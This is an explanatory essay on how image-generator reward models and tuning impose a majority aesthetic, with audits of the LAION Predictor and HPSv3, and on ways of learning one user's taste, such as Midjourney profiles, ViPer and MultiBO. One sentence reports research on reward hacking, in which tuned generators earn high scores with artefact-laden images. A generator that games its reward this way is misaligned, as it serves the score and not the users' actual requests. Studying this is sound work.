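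In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the Predictor on three collections. One was LAION's own dataset of about 1.2 billion images with English captions and scores of at least 4.5. The others were 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art. They compared images above and below a score of 6.5, which researchers often use to mark high-quality images. In LAION's dataset, about 625,000 images score at least 6.5, or roughly one in 1,900.

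The Predictor's taste is easiest to see in the WikiArt results.

| WikiArt genre | Images | Median score | Share scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscape | 4,602 | 5.97 | 11.7% |
| Portrait | 14,112 | 5.90 | 4.9% |
| Landscape | 13,358 | 5.87 | 3.8% |
| Illustration | 1,902 | 5.36 | 0.6% |
| Nude painting | 1,923 | 5.45 | 0.2% |
| Abstract painting | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0% |

Realist, Romantic and Impressionist pictures did well, while Cubism, Pop Art and Abstract Expressionism almost never passed. Édouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, two French painters of city scenes, had 376 of their 384 pictures pass, about a sixth of all the WikiArt pictures that passed. Picasso had one of 762 pass, and Dalí none of 479.

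No abstract painting reached even 6. Averaging may explain part of this. Suppose every viewer gives one picture a 7, while half the viewers give another picture a 10 and the rest give it a 2. The first picture passes with an average of 7, but the second averages 6 and fails, even though half its viewers gave it a 10. Private taste makes up about three quarters of stable taste in abstract art, so abstract pictures probably often divide viewers in this way. Schuhmann trained the Predictor on average ratings, although his largest source of ratings also recorded how widely the votes spread, and its creators noticed that pictures with a wide spread tended to be unconventional.

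Only 177 of the museum's images reached 6.5, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the African, Oceanian, Native American, Egyptian, Islamic, ancient West Asian, or Greek and Roman collections. Taylor and colleagues call this apparent preference for Western and Japanese art an "imperial gaze", but they also suggest that the Predictor may score flat, figurative pictures higher than photographs of objects. Their figures support the second explanation, because European objects did no better than the others. Only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts passed, and none of 6,887 medieval ones did. Whatever the cause, a generator trained only on images above the threshold would have almost no Islamic or Egyptian art to learn from.

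The auditors also counted words in the captions of LAION's own dataset. Captions that mention women, Hindus, Buddhists or Christians are more common above 6.5 than chance would predict, and captions that mention men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims are less common. "Woman" or "women" appears in 15,706 captions above the threshold, and "gay" in 102. But captions are only a rough guide to what pictures show. Images whose captions mention Asian or African people pass more often than those whose captions mention Europeans, perhaps because people seldom caption a white person as white.

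The Predictor's taste is less surprising given who supplied its ratings. About 60% of the 428,632 training images are photographs from dpchallenge.com, an English-language contest site whose members posted and rated them between 2002 and 2012. Another 34% are generated images rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, the 50 most active of whom gave 87% of the ratings. The remaining 6% are images that Schuhmann added to help the Predictor judge pictures with lettering, and 18 volunteers rated them. Most images in these two smaller sets have a single rating, which may reflect one person's whim. The ratings also measure different things, because contest voters judged a photograph against a theme, such as skyscapes, while the volunteers judged each image on its own.

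Schuhmann chose the Predictor's design by looking at the results, and he weighted the three sets by his own "subjective taste". He was open about this and asked for volunteers to improve on his work, but by January 2026 LAION had released no successor.

Other developers have noticed biases in the Predictor, though not the same ones. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a strong preference for oil paintings. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) gives examples of high scores for anime and casual snapshots, and attributes them to training data from AI-art communities, although those communities supplied only about a third of the images. The audit deserves more weight than a few examples because it covers some 330,000 artworks, but it has no category for anime, so both accounts could be right. Both teams responded by training their own aesthetic scorers on new ratings, which replaces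 one group's taste with another's.

### Choosing annotators and dropping disagreement

After the first stage of training, developers need people to compare pictures. HPSv3's annotators were mostly young, and the largest group (38.65%) was aged 21 to 30. Ma and colleagues consider this an advantage because young people know current fashions, but they also write in their list of limitations that they did not collect annotators' ages.

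To qualify, each annotator judged 20 pairs of images from a set of 600 that 20 professional artists had already judged, and had to match the artists on at least 16. This keeps out people who click at random, who would pass about six times in 1,000, but it also selects for taste. A careful person who agrees with the artists on 90% of pairs would pass 96% of the time, while an equally careful person who agrees on 70% would pass 24% of the time. The artists' own judgements converged at a rate of 80%. If that means a typical artist agreed with the group's choice on 80% of pairs, more than a third of the artists would fail the test.

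*Human Preference Score v2* (2023) reports that the previous version of the same reward model relied on annotators without special training in art. The meaning of "human preference" in the name has therefore changed between versions. The question that annotators answer may matter as well. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) presents evidence that reward models inherit a bias toward attractive faces from their annotators. The bias is weaker in ImageReward, whose annotator instructions put the least emphasis on personal or aesthetic preference. The instructions are a plausible cause, but one model is not enough to confirm it.

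Developers then decide what to do when annotators disagree. For HPSv3, between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, and the developers kept only pairs with at least 95% confidence. Confidence can be higher than the rate of agreement. In one example from Ma and colleagues, eight of nine annotators agree and the confidence is 0.98.

Suppose that a pair of pictures passes the filter only if at least eight of nine voters agree, and that 60% of people prefer glossy pictures while 40% prefer grainy ones. A pair with one picture of each kind would pass only about 7% of the time, and the vote would favour the glossy picture in about 95% of the pairs that passed. The reward model would therefore be trained on data in which a 60% majority looks nearly unanimous.

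However, the filter covers less of the training data than Guo and colleagues imply. It applied to 652,000 of about 1.5 million pairs. A separate model, trained on hand-picked examples, selected another 250,000. The remaining 620,000, which were not subject to the 95% rule, came from two older datasets and from the choices of users of the image generator Midjourney. Some disagreement therefore reached HPSv3, but there is little of it in the data its developers collected themselves.

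### How tuning exaggerates a majority

Even if developers keep every vote, tuning can turn a majority's taste into nearly the only taste a generator serves. With the same 60/40 split and no filter, the glossy style's score advantage is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, as in the earlier Bradley–Terry example. The developers then adjust the generator to maximise

average score − β × (distance from the starting generator)

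The distance is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The number β sets the strength of the penalty on that distance. Developers include this penalty partly because, as *GARDO* (2025) explains, a generator can otherwise drift toward images that the reward model can't score reliably.

The best solution multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(score/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the starting generator produces the two styles equally often, the original probabilities cancel out and the odds of a glossy picture against a grainy one are

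e^(0.41/β) = 1.5^(1/β)

| β | Odds of glossy to grainy | Share of glossy pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.01 | about 4 × 10^17 to 1 | practically 100% |

The output matches the split among people only at β = 1. At β = 0.1, Ruth would need to generate about 59 pictures on average to get one grainy one, even though 40% of people share her preference.

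Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell prove the general result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025). They report that β usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1 for language models, which also acquire default styles through tuning. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that, with no penalty, a generator that maximises its score would always produce the majority's choice, even if the split were only 51 to 49.

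These percentages don't carry over exactly to a real image generator. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the scores, which varies between reward models. Developers may also stop training before the generator reaches the best solution. The percentages also depend on how often the untuned generator made each kind of picture. If it made four grainy pictures for every glossy one, then after tuning at β = 0.1 it would still make glossy pictures about 94% of the time.

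Slocum and colleagues point out that when disagreement comes from random error, exaggerating the majority's taste removes the error, as a majority vote would. But a generic reward model can't distinguish such error from a lasting minority taste, so the tuning removes both.

Their remedy splits the penalty into two parts, so developers can control how varied the outputs are separately from how close they stay to the starting generator. At one setting the outputs match the split in the population. In tests on a language model, a middle setting worked best, because quality fell when variety was very high. An image tool tuned to match the population would still give Ruth glossy pictures 60% of the time, but she could find a grainy one in a small batch.

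Common ways of ranking generators give developers who want to top a leaderboard a reason to drop minority styles. *Inclusive Artificial Intelligence* (Arumugam, Dong and Van Roy, 2023) analyses contests in which a randomly chosen person sees one output from each of two tools and picks a winner. Suppose that 60% of people prefer glossy pictures to grainy ones, and that one tool always makes glossy pictures while the other makes 60% glossy and 40% grainy. If people toss a coin when both pictures have the same style, the first tool wins 54% of the contests. The paper proves that every tool has a rival that always gives the same output for a given prompt and can expect to do at least as well.

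Tuning can also change who and what appears in the pictures. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that optimising images for high HPS or ImageReward scores made varied subjects converge on White ones, while optimising for PickScore increased exposed skin the most. Generic rewards can make pictures plainly worse. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that images with unrealistic artefacts earned high scores.

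### Asking for an unconventional picture

A strong default does less harm if users can override it by asking. Guo and colleagues tested whether they can, using 300 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. For each caption, they picked two to four visual qualities, such as lighting, colour or detail, and took the description of a bad rating for each from an existing guide for annotators. The language model Qwen3-VL then worked these descriptions into the caption, producing prompts for images with flaws such as smudged shapes, broken objects or very poor light.

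Ten generators each made one picture from the plain caption and one from the altered prompt. The researchers scored both pictures with HPSv3 against the plain caption, so the score measures conventional polish. A generator that follows the altered prompt should therefore score much lower on its second picture.

| Generator | What it is | Score, plain caption | Score, altered prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
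| Flux Dev | Starting point for the next two | 12.2 | 9.1 | −3.2 |
| DanceFlux | Tuned for general appeal | 13.9 | 12.8 | −1.1 |
| PrefFlux | Tuned for complex instructions | 13.0 | 10.2 | −2.8 |
| Flux Krea | Tuned to its team's taste | 12.1 | 7.7 | −4.4 |
| SDXL | Base model | 8.5 | 4.4 | −4.0 |
| Playground | SDXL variant tuned for appeal | 11.3 | 7.1 | −4.2 |
| SD3.5M | Base model | 11.7 | 6.5 | −5.2 |
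| SD3.5M-GenEval | Tuned to follow prompts | 11.5 | 6.6 | −4.9 |
| SD3.5M-PickScore | Tuned for appeal | 13.5 | 10.7 | −2.8 |
| Nano Banana | Google's closed model | 12.1 | 2.7 | −9.4 |

DanceFlux hardly changed its pictures when the prompt was altered. In about 64% of cases, the picture it made from the altered prompt fitted that prompt no better than the one it made from the plain caption. When asked for something rough, all three generators tuned for appeal made more polished pictures than their base models did. DanceFlux and Playground also improved on their plain-caption picture's fit to the altered prompt less often than their base models did, but SD3.5M-PickScore showed no reliable difference on that measure.

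The reward models did worse than the generators. Guo and colleagues showed each reward model the altered prompt and both pictures, and counted how often it gave the higher score to the picture that fitted the prompt better. HPSv3 did so in 38.1% of pairs, HPSv2.1 in 56.5%, ImageReward in 76.2% and PickScore in 85.1%. BLIP-L, an image-text matching network with no preference tuning, did so in 96.5%, so the prompts were not too complicated for a small network to follow.

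The accuracies can mislead, because the published figures imply that the unconventional picture was the right answer in roughly nine pairs out of ten or more. A scorer that always chose the unconventional picture would do nearly as well as BLIP-L. The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on this imbalance, and a score of 0.5 is chance. HPSv3 gets 0.385 on this measure and BLIP-L gets 0.888. The gap is a little smaller than the gap in accuracy, but HPSv3 is still below chance.

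Within the HPS family, accuracy on this test fell from 0.835 for the first version to 0.565 for HPSv2.1 and 0.381 for HPSv3. Yet HPSv3 predicts average preference better than its predecessors, scoring 76.9% on Ma and colleagues' test set, compared with 65.3% for HPSv2. A reward model can evidently get better at predicting average preference while getting worse at recognising what an unusual user asked for.

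### Sad faces, blurred photographs and paintings

For a more controlled test, Guo and colleagues generated happy faces and edited them to look sad, angry or fearful, aiming to leave everything else unchanged. They then gave each reward model a prompt that described the negative emotion. HPSv3 scored the edited face above the happy one only 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so 96%, 79% and 95% of the time.

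Generators showed the same tendency. The researchers wrote 30 neutral prompts with a blank for the emotion, filled the blank with each of four emotions, and used BLIP to score how well the resulting faces showed the requested emotion. DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happy faces but 0.27 for angry ones, while Flux Dev scored about 0.50 for both. Someone who asks DanceFlux for a furious portrait may well get a calm or cheerful one. An earlier study found that generators lean toward negative emotions, so the bias probably depends on how developers tuned each model.

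The experiment with real photographs matters most for Ruth. Guo and colleagues gathered 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain, strange exposure and similar effects from AVA, the contest collection that also supplied most of the LAION Predictor's training images. For each photograph, a language model wrote one caption that included the effect and one that left it out. A generator made a clean picture from the caption without the effect. HPSv3 then scored both the photograph and the clean picture against the caption that included it.

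The clean pictures scored 5.90 points higher on average, and 13.2 points higher where the effect was analogue degradation. Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 5.9 means that more than 99 people in 100 would choose the clean picture, which seems unlikely if they had just asked for grain.

The researchers consider the comparison fair because HPSv3's training data includes real photographs. But Ma and colleagues kept only the top 10% of those photographs in each category, as ranked by their own aesthetic scorer, so blurred or grainy ones were probably rare. HPSv3 may score such pictures low because its training data contained few of them. The low scores would still be harmful, since a generator tuned on HPSv3 would learn to avoid such pictures.

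Paintings also scored low on HPSv3. About 10,000 of them averaged 5.86, while the generator SDXL averages 8.20 on HPSv3's own benchmark. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. A conference poster by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) lists scores of 1.73 for Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* and −4.28 for one landscape. BLIP matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so their content is not hard for a network to recognise. Still, the paintings are weaker evidence than the photographs, because their captions differ from the benchmark's prompts and no painting was compared with a cleaner version of the same scene.

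### How far to trust these results

Other models did most of the judging in these experiments. Qwen3-VL both wrote the altered prompts and judged which picture fitted them, so it might favour pictures that match its own interpretation of, say, a chaotic composition. Guo and colleagues checked its judgements against those of human raters and found a kappa of 0.80, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5 agreed with Qwen3-VL on 85% of pairs. BLIP was compared with the reward models and also judged the generated faces. Judging errors could change the order of generators with similar results, but they are unlikely to explain the difference between DanceFlux and Nano Banana.

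The prompts are a bigger limitation because few people write like that. They request several faults at once, in language from a guide to bad pictures. Ruth's "dim and grainy" is much milder. A tuned generator might follow it readily or ignore it because it is so easy to miss, and the experiments don't show which.

Nano Banana did well on both kinds of picture. Its pictures were about as polished as Flux Dev's with plain captions, and its score dropped almost three times as far as Flux Dev's with altered prompts. However, the researchers retried whenever it failed to return an image, and because the model is closed, outsiders can't tell which part of its training explains this performance.

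### Measuring the default of any image tool

A useful test has to measure separately what a tool does unprompted and what it can do when asked. *DIMCIM* (2025) calls these the "Does-It" and "Can-It" metrics. *DefaultShift* (2026), which audits whether faster versions of generators keep the defaults of the originals, offers a guide to the number of images. It combines 48 objects with four prompt templates and generates 32 images for each combination, or 64 to confirm a result. One person can do a smaller version:

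1. Write about ten prompts that name a subject but no look, such as "a cabin by a lake". Include faces, scenery, buildings and something abstract. Turn off any memory or personalisation.
2. Generate 32 images for each prompt and keep them all. Picking out the good ones would measure the tester's taste.
3. Label every image for medium, main colour, background, lighting, viewpoint and mood, and allow "unclear" as an answer. If a model does the labelling, have a person label a sample to check it.
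4. Work out how common each label is. If 26 of 32 cabins are glossy photographs, the share is 81%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 64 images the margin is about 10.
5. Repeat each prompt with one explicit change, such as "dim and grainy" or "in flat gouache", and count the pictures that comply. Try a mild change first, then a strong one.

The distance between two tools is half the sum of the differences between their shares. If one tool makes 80% photographs, 15% paintings and 5% drawings, and another makes 50%, 30% and 20%, the differences are 30, 15 and 15 points, so the distance is 30 points. Small samples make this number too large, because even two batches from the same tool will differ by chance. Measuring the distance between two such batches first shows how much of the gap between the tools could be due to chance.

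If 81% of a tool's cabin pictures are glossy by default but nearly all turn grainy on request, Ruth can get what she wants by asking, and a tool that knew her taste could add the request to the prompt for her. If only a third turn grainy, knowing her taste better won't help much as long as the prompt is the only way to convey it to the generator. She would need another generator, or a way to change this one that doesn't depend on words.

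## Collecting evidence of one person's taste

A tool needs evidence that Ruth likes dim, grainy pictures before it can add "dim and grainy" to her prompts. It can collect this evidence by asking her to compare pictures, rate them, comment on them or supply some of her own, and by recording what she does with the pictures it makes.

### What each kind of evidence records

| Evidence | What it records | Cost to the user | How it can mislead |
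|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Which of two outputs she prefers | A few seconds each, but often hundreds of them | She may dislike both |
| Rating | How much she likes one output | A few seconds each, and the effort of keeping to one scale | Her standard may shift as she goes |
| Written comment | What she likes or dislikes, and why | A minute or more of writing | She may not be able to name what she responds to |
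| Reference images | Examples that appeal to her | Finding the images | She may like the subject and not the look |
| Traces of use | What she saves, deletes or regenerates | None | People do the same thing for many reasons |

Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, prefer choices to ratings because people find it hard to score how far a picture is from what they want. Choices also avoid the problem that some people rate more harshly than others. But if Ruth picks one of two glossy cabin pictures, her choice doesn't show that she wouldn't hang either. A rating of 2 out of 10 or a "neither" button would show that.

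Choices and ratings don't record why a person likes or dislikes an image. *ViPer* (Salehi, Shafiei et al., 2024) gives the example of someone who likes cool colours and realistic art but dislikes pixel art. When she is shown pixel art in cool colours, she has to give one rating for both the colours and the style. If she clicks "like", the tool may learn that she enjoys pixel art. In a written comment, she could say that she likes the colours but not the style.

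Reference images are ambiguous in a different way. The Decoder's *Midjourney adds faster model customization and mood board support* shows a board of 1970s holiday photographs that includes a canoe, a VW Beetle, mountains and Christmas decorations. Its owner might have chosen the photographs for their faded colours or for their subjects, such as the Beetle. Style-reference systems try to copy the look without the subject, but they can't identify which parts of the look matter to the owner. When Salehi and colleagues used Textual Inversion to learn a user's taste from liked and disliked pictures, it worked poorly if the pictures were too varied.

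Traces of use are plentiful and take no extra effort to collect, but they are the hardest evidence to interpret. Ruth may regenerate a picture because she hates it, because the rower has three arms, or because she wonders what else might turn up. Traces are more useful for checking other evidence. If Ruth praises grain in her comments but keeps deleting grainy pictures, the tool should ask her about it.

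### Midjourney's taste profiles

The image generator Midjourney has offered personalisation since June 2024. Until then, it filled the gaps in a prompt with preferences that generally reflected those of its whole community, as The Decoder reported in *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*. In the original system, described in Midjourney's early help page *Personalization*, users ranked pairs of images on the website, then added a short parameter to a prompt to apply their own taste. A setting called "stylize", with a range of 0 to 1000 and a default of 100, controlled how much the profile affected the picture. Each user also had a shortcode, and anyone who knew it could generate pictures with that user's taste.

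Late in 2024 the company made profiles quicker to build. According to Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards*, users need 40 ratings to start, a profile should be fairly stable by 200, and 2,000 will still noticeably improve it. At five seconds per rating, that is about three minutes, 17 minutes and nearly three hours. "Stable" presumably means that further ratings don't change the results much. A stable profile could still be inaccurate if the pictures Ruth rated never included anything she loves.

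The same release let users keep several profiles for different projects and build moodboards from uploaded images. Midjourney turned personalisation on by default with V7 in April 2025. Users had to rank at least 200 pairs to try the early version, according to Engadget's *Midjourney launches its new V7 AI image model*.

When Midjourney announced its next version, *V8 Alpha*, it said it was still working on the default aesthetics and urged users to turn on personalisation, and even to raise the strength to 1000. Because the profiles were also making up for an unfinished house style, it is hard to judge how well they worked. A user who preferred her pictures at 1000 might have done so because they suited her, or only because they no longer had the unfinished look. She could find out by trying a stranger's shortcode. If she liked those pictures just as much, her own ratings had contributed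 little.

That advice applied to a model Midjourney soon replaced. The company made V8.1 the default, said that its aesthetics and personalisation were consistent with V7, and kept the V8.0 alpha available for two more weeks. The newest main model in its announcements is V8.2. In *Version 8.2*, Midjourney promises that personalisation will "understand" a user's taste much better, especially if the user has rated a lot of images, and that new profiles will draw on a larger and improved pool of pictures. Old ratings still count, because Midjourney's *Using the Website* lists the V7 global profile as compatible with V8.2.

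Midjourney has also changed how it collects ratings on the web. Its *Personalization and Web Updates* introduces a scrolling list in which users click on images, and describes it as faster, more accurate and less likely to make people anxious than one-on-one comparisons. But unlike a comparison, the list doesn't show whether Ruth dislikes a picture she scrolls past without clicking or didn't look at it.

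These announcements don't explain how Midjourney turns ratings into a profile, how much it fills gaps with other people's ratings, or how it decided that 200 ratings are enough. They also include no test results to support the company's claims about accuracy.

### From comments to attributes

ViPer, which Salehi and colleagues built at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, is a well-documented system that learns from comments. The researchers generated about 50 images in very different styles. Each user comments only once, picking some of the images and writing freely about what she likes or dislikes, why, and what emotions they evoke. Detailed comments on eight images can be enough.

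A model then converts her comments into a list of attributes she likes and a list of those she dislikes. To train it, the researchers needed comments from people whose tastes they already knew. No such dataset existed, so they made one. Language models proposed about 500 visual attributes in 20 categories, such as texture and colour palette. The researchers then created 5,000 simulated people, each with an average of 50 liked and disliked attributes, and had GPT-4 write comments on images as each of them, with occasional typos and sarcasm. They trained an open vision-language model, IDEFICS2, to recover the attributes from the comments. The trained model can also pick up attributes outside the 500, such as a colour the user mentions.

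Salehi and colleagues did not ask users to tick attributes on a list, though that would be simpler, because they expected 500 choices to be tedious and some attributes to be hard to picture out of context.

ViPer applies the lists without retraining the generator. The generator's text encoder, written E below, turns words into numbers that guide the picture. ViPer replaces the encoded prompt with

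E(prompt) + β × (E(liked attributes) − E(disliked attributes))

At every denoising step, ViPer has the network predict the noise once with the attributes the user likes and once with those she dislikes. It multiplies the difference by β and adds the result to the usual prediction. When β is 0, the user gets the ordinary picture. Raising β moves the picture toward what she likes and away from what she dislikes, and ViPer reports that the picture stayed faithful to the prompt up to a β of 1.

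Twenty people tested ViPer. Each commented on 8 to 20 images, then ranked sets of eight new pictures by appeal. In one test, ViPer had personalised one picture in each set for the participant and left the other seven unpersonalised. Participants ranked their own picture first 86.1% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. This figure may overstate how well ViPer matched their taste, because one stylised picture among seven ordinary ones stands out and people may enjoy the novelty. In the other test, ViPer had personalised the other seven pictures for other participants. People still ranked their own first 65.4% of the time, which is better evidence that the comments contained information about individual taste.

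Neither test shows that comments work better than the same amount of time spent on pairs. Salehi and colleagues show pictures comparing their method with ones based on rankings, likes and reference images, but only for one user. Each method also steers the generator differently, so a better picture might come from better steering rather than better evidence.

Comments may also convey dislikes less clearly than likes. In a check with simulated people, GPT-4 inferred each person's attributes from their comments, then tried to pick that person's actual list of attributes out of five. It succeeded 92.4% of the time using only the likes and 45.8% using only the dislikes, compared with 20% for guessing. It may be worth asking Ruth directly what she dislikes.

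Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that some people struggle to put their preferences into words. Their text encoder also reads at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so some of a user's attributes may get lost.

### Informative and uninformative pairs

Some questions waste Ruth's time. Suppose the tool assigns a 50% probability to her preferring grainy pictures and 50% to her preferring clean ones. When two pictures differ only in grain, it assigns a 90% probability to her choosing the kind she prefers.

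| Pair | Chance she picks A if she prefers grain | Chance she picks A if she prefers clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| A: grainy cabin. B: the same cabin, clean | 90% | 10% |
| A and B: two nearly identical clean cabins | 50% | 50% |
| A: clean cabin. B: clean cabin with a melted roof | 97% | 97% |

If she picks A in the first pair, the probability that she prefers grain rises from 50% to 90%. A second such pick, in a pair with a different subject, raises it to almost 99%. Her answers to the other two pairs would not change the probability, because people who prefer grain and people who don't would answer them the same way.

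The tool gives 50/50 odds for both pairs, in the first case because it has not learned Ruth's taste and in the second because she hardly cares. It should therefore look for pairs on which its competing theories of Ruth make different predictions, not just pairs whose outcome is uncertain.

It is also hard to tell what someone likes from a pair that differs in too many ways. If Ruth prefers a dim, grainy photograph to a bright, clean painting, she may like the dimness, the grain or the medium. A good next pair would be a dim, clean photograph and a bright, grainy one, which would separate the dimness from the grain.

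### Letting the system choose the next question

Preferential Bayesian optimisation automatically chooses which question to ask the user next. The system estimates how much the user would like each possible output and how uncertain that estimate is, and updates both each time the user makes a choice. Rajagopalan and colleagues use a version called MultiBO for someone who has a particular image in mind, such as the street she grew up on, and can't get any closer to it by rewording the prompt.

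MultiBO shows four variants of the picture, and the user selects the one or more that come closest. If she selects one, the system treats her choice with a four-way version of the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing variant i is

e^(score of i) / (sum of e^score over all four variants)

It then looks for the variant with the highest expected improvement, the average amount by which it would beat the best one so far, counting any shortfall as zero. Suppose one variant is sure to be 0.1 better, while another has an even chance of being 1 better or 1 worse. Their expected improvements are 0.1 and 0.5, so MultiBO chooses the second. If that variant turns out worse, the user still has the earlier picture. The next four variants lie between the current best and this new candidate, with random changes mostly in the directions that MultiBO estimates matter most to her.

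Rajagopalan and colleagues use four pictures because a choice between two carries at most one bit of information, the equivalent of one yes-or-no answer. Choosing one of four carries at most two bits, and choosing a group of any size from the four carries just under four. Real answers carry less, since some are easy to predict. To keep the search manageable, MultiBO shifts and bends the generator's internal features during the first fifth of the denoising, which takes far fewer settings than adjusting pixels.

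In the experiments, people chose a target image and guided MultiBO toward it for 50 rounds. The final images scored 0.936 for similarity to the target on a measure based on CLIP. When that measure replaced the person, with direct access to the target, the score was 0.925. People evidently noticed useful differences that the measure did not capture. Their final images were still far from matching the target. They scored 0.55 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference where 0 means identical, while a method that steered the generator directly toward the target scored 0.20.

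Over fifty rounds, Ruth also has to look at 200 pictures, with a wait between rounds, to get one image. MultiBO learns a specification for that image, so the search for her next picture starts from nothing. The same mathematics could learn her taste if the questions covered many subjects, but expected improvement would then be the wrong way to choose which pictures to show her. It favours pictures she might love now, while the most informative pair may include one she is likely to hate.

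*Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes Google's PASTA, an agent that personalises images by expanding the user's prompt over several turns. It uses a multimodal language model to write the expansions and an image generator to make the pictures. For "a cabin by a lake", such an agent could offer one expansion with fog and film grain and another with strong outlines and flat colour, then build on whichever Ruth chose. The researchers trained PASTA with reinforcement learning, which can reward a whole sequence of turns, so the agent can learn to offer early options that lead to better results later.

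Training an agent this way takes more conversations than researchers can easily collect. The PASTA team recorded real interactions, fitted models of what users value and how they choose, and used these models to simulate more users. People who evaluated PASTA reported significantly higher satisfaction. But simulated users can only have tastes that the fitted models represent, so an agent trained on them may be worse at questioning people with unusual taste, who need those questions most.

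An agent that can hold a conversation can also ask questions such as "Is this for your wall or for a book cover?", and one answer may clarify something that dozens of pairwise comparisons would leave unclear.

### Mistaking an answer for taste

Even well-chosen questions reveal preferences only among the options shown. Suppose the tool draws its pairs at random from a generator like the heavily tuned one in the earlier example, which makes one grainy picture in 59. Forty pairs contain 80 pictures, so Ruth sees one or two grainy ones on average, and about a quarter of the time she sees none. With 200 pairs, she sees about seven on average. Midjourney's larger pool for V8.2 may help, depending on how varied it is. A developer can also deliberately add unfashionable pictures to the pool or let users add their own.

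The problem gets worse if the profile determines what the user sees. Midjourney's "For You" page, which shows other people's work, depends mostly on the user's global profile, according to Midjourney's help pages. On Niji Journey, its sister service for anime, liking images in the feed changes the global profile very slightly, according to *Introducing personalization on mobile*. If a service both selects images using the profile and updates the profile from likes, a user's likes come mainly from pictures that her profile already favoured.

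A tool can also mistake what someone wants for one project for their lasting taste, as with the darker picture that Ruth wanted for a ghost story. Separate profiles can help. On Niji Journey, likes affect only the global profile, not the ones users create for particular projects. But users have to remember to switch profiles, which isn't necessary if the tool stores each choice with the job it came from.

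People may also choose the picture that impresses them over the one they would use. Comparing thumbnails side by side, they will probably pick a stormy lake with gold light over a plain grey one. But if Ruth wants a background for a recipe card, the recipe would be hard to read over the storm. How often this happens is an open question, but a developer can reduce the risk by asking "Which would you put on the card?" instead of "Which is better?", and by checking her answers against the pictures she later prints.

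Incentives can also weaken the evidence. Midjourney may reward users with extra computing time for tasks such as rating images, and someone who rates for the reward has a reason to click quickly.

### What a taste profile can disclose

A taste profile may reveal more about Ruth than how she likes pictures to look. If Bourdieu was right that taste follows class and schooling, a company could try to guess her education from her ratings. Comments reveal even more, particularly in a system like ViPer that asks about emotions. Ruth might explain that she dislikes lilies because they remind her of her father's funeral, though the tool needed only "no lilies". Moodboards can also contain family photographs.

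Taste may also help to identify people. To check their training data, Salehi and colleagues gave GPT-4 a single comment and the attribute lists of five simulated people, and it named the comment's author 83.4% of the time, against 20% by chance. They had designed the simulated people to be very different from one another. Picking one real person out of thousands would be much harder, but a real user may leave hundreds of ratings and comments to work from.

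Sharing a profile reveals some of a person's taste even if the ratings stay hidden. Anyone with Ruth's Midjourney shortcode can add it to a few dozen neutral prompts and see what she seems to like. She can avoid this by building a separate profile to share, if the service lets her share only that one. A developer can delete her comments once the tool has extracted the attributes, and let her delete the attributes too. A written list such as ViPer's is easier for her to inspect and correct than a numerical profile, but also easier for others to read if it leaks.

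## Fitting a model of one person's taste from few judgements

Suppose Ruth has picked the picture she prefers from each of forty pairs. Those choices give at most as much information as forty yes-or-no answers. ViPer's list contains about 500 visual attributes, so recording her taste in full would take about 500 such answers, even if she simply liked or disliked each attribute.

A model with a separate weight for every attribute will still seem to fit Ruth perfectly. When a model has more weights than she has made choices, some setting of the weights will usually reproduce every choice, even if she tossed a coin each time. Such a model has memorised her choices and may predict the next one no better than chance. Developers can describe pictures with fewer numbers, which leaves less to learn about each person. They can also use pooling, which fills the gaps in one person's data with what is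 known about other people.

### From choices to weights

*Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does both. Its system, PAT, learns only from pairwise comparisons, without comments or a description of the user.

They began with 50,000 images from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of choices people made in a web application while generating pictures from their own prompts. A vision-language model checked each image for 512 attributes from ViPer's list and recorded 1 for each attribute it found and 0 for the rest.

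An autoencoder then compressed the 512 ones and zeros into 50 numbers. The first half of this network reduces the input to a short list of numbers, and the second half rebuilds the input from that list. Training adjusts both halves to make the rebuilt version as close as possible to the original. Compression works because attributes tend to occur together. If film grain, faded colour and soft focus often appear in the same pictures, one number can record most of the information about all three. The 50 numbers are mixtures of attributes like this, so few will have an obvious name.

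Next, Bai and colleagues trained a smaller network, the evaluator, to score any picture on the 50 dimensions. They trained it on about 36,000 pairs of pictures, with two goals. The first was for every score to be higher for the picture the person chose. The second was for each score to be higher for the picture with more of its dimension, in the third of pairs that differ most on that dimension. These goals conflict when someone chose the picture with less of the dimension. As a result, all 50 scores partly measure what people in general like, and a user who dislikes what most people like may need negative weights to cancel that out.

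The personal part of the model is a list of 50 weights, written λ, one for each dimension. A picture's score for user u is the weighted sum

score = λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + … + λ₅₀s₅₀

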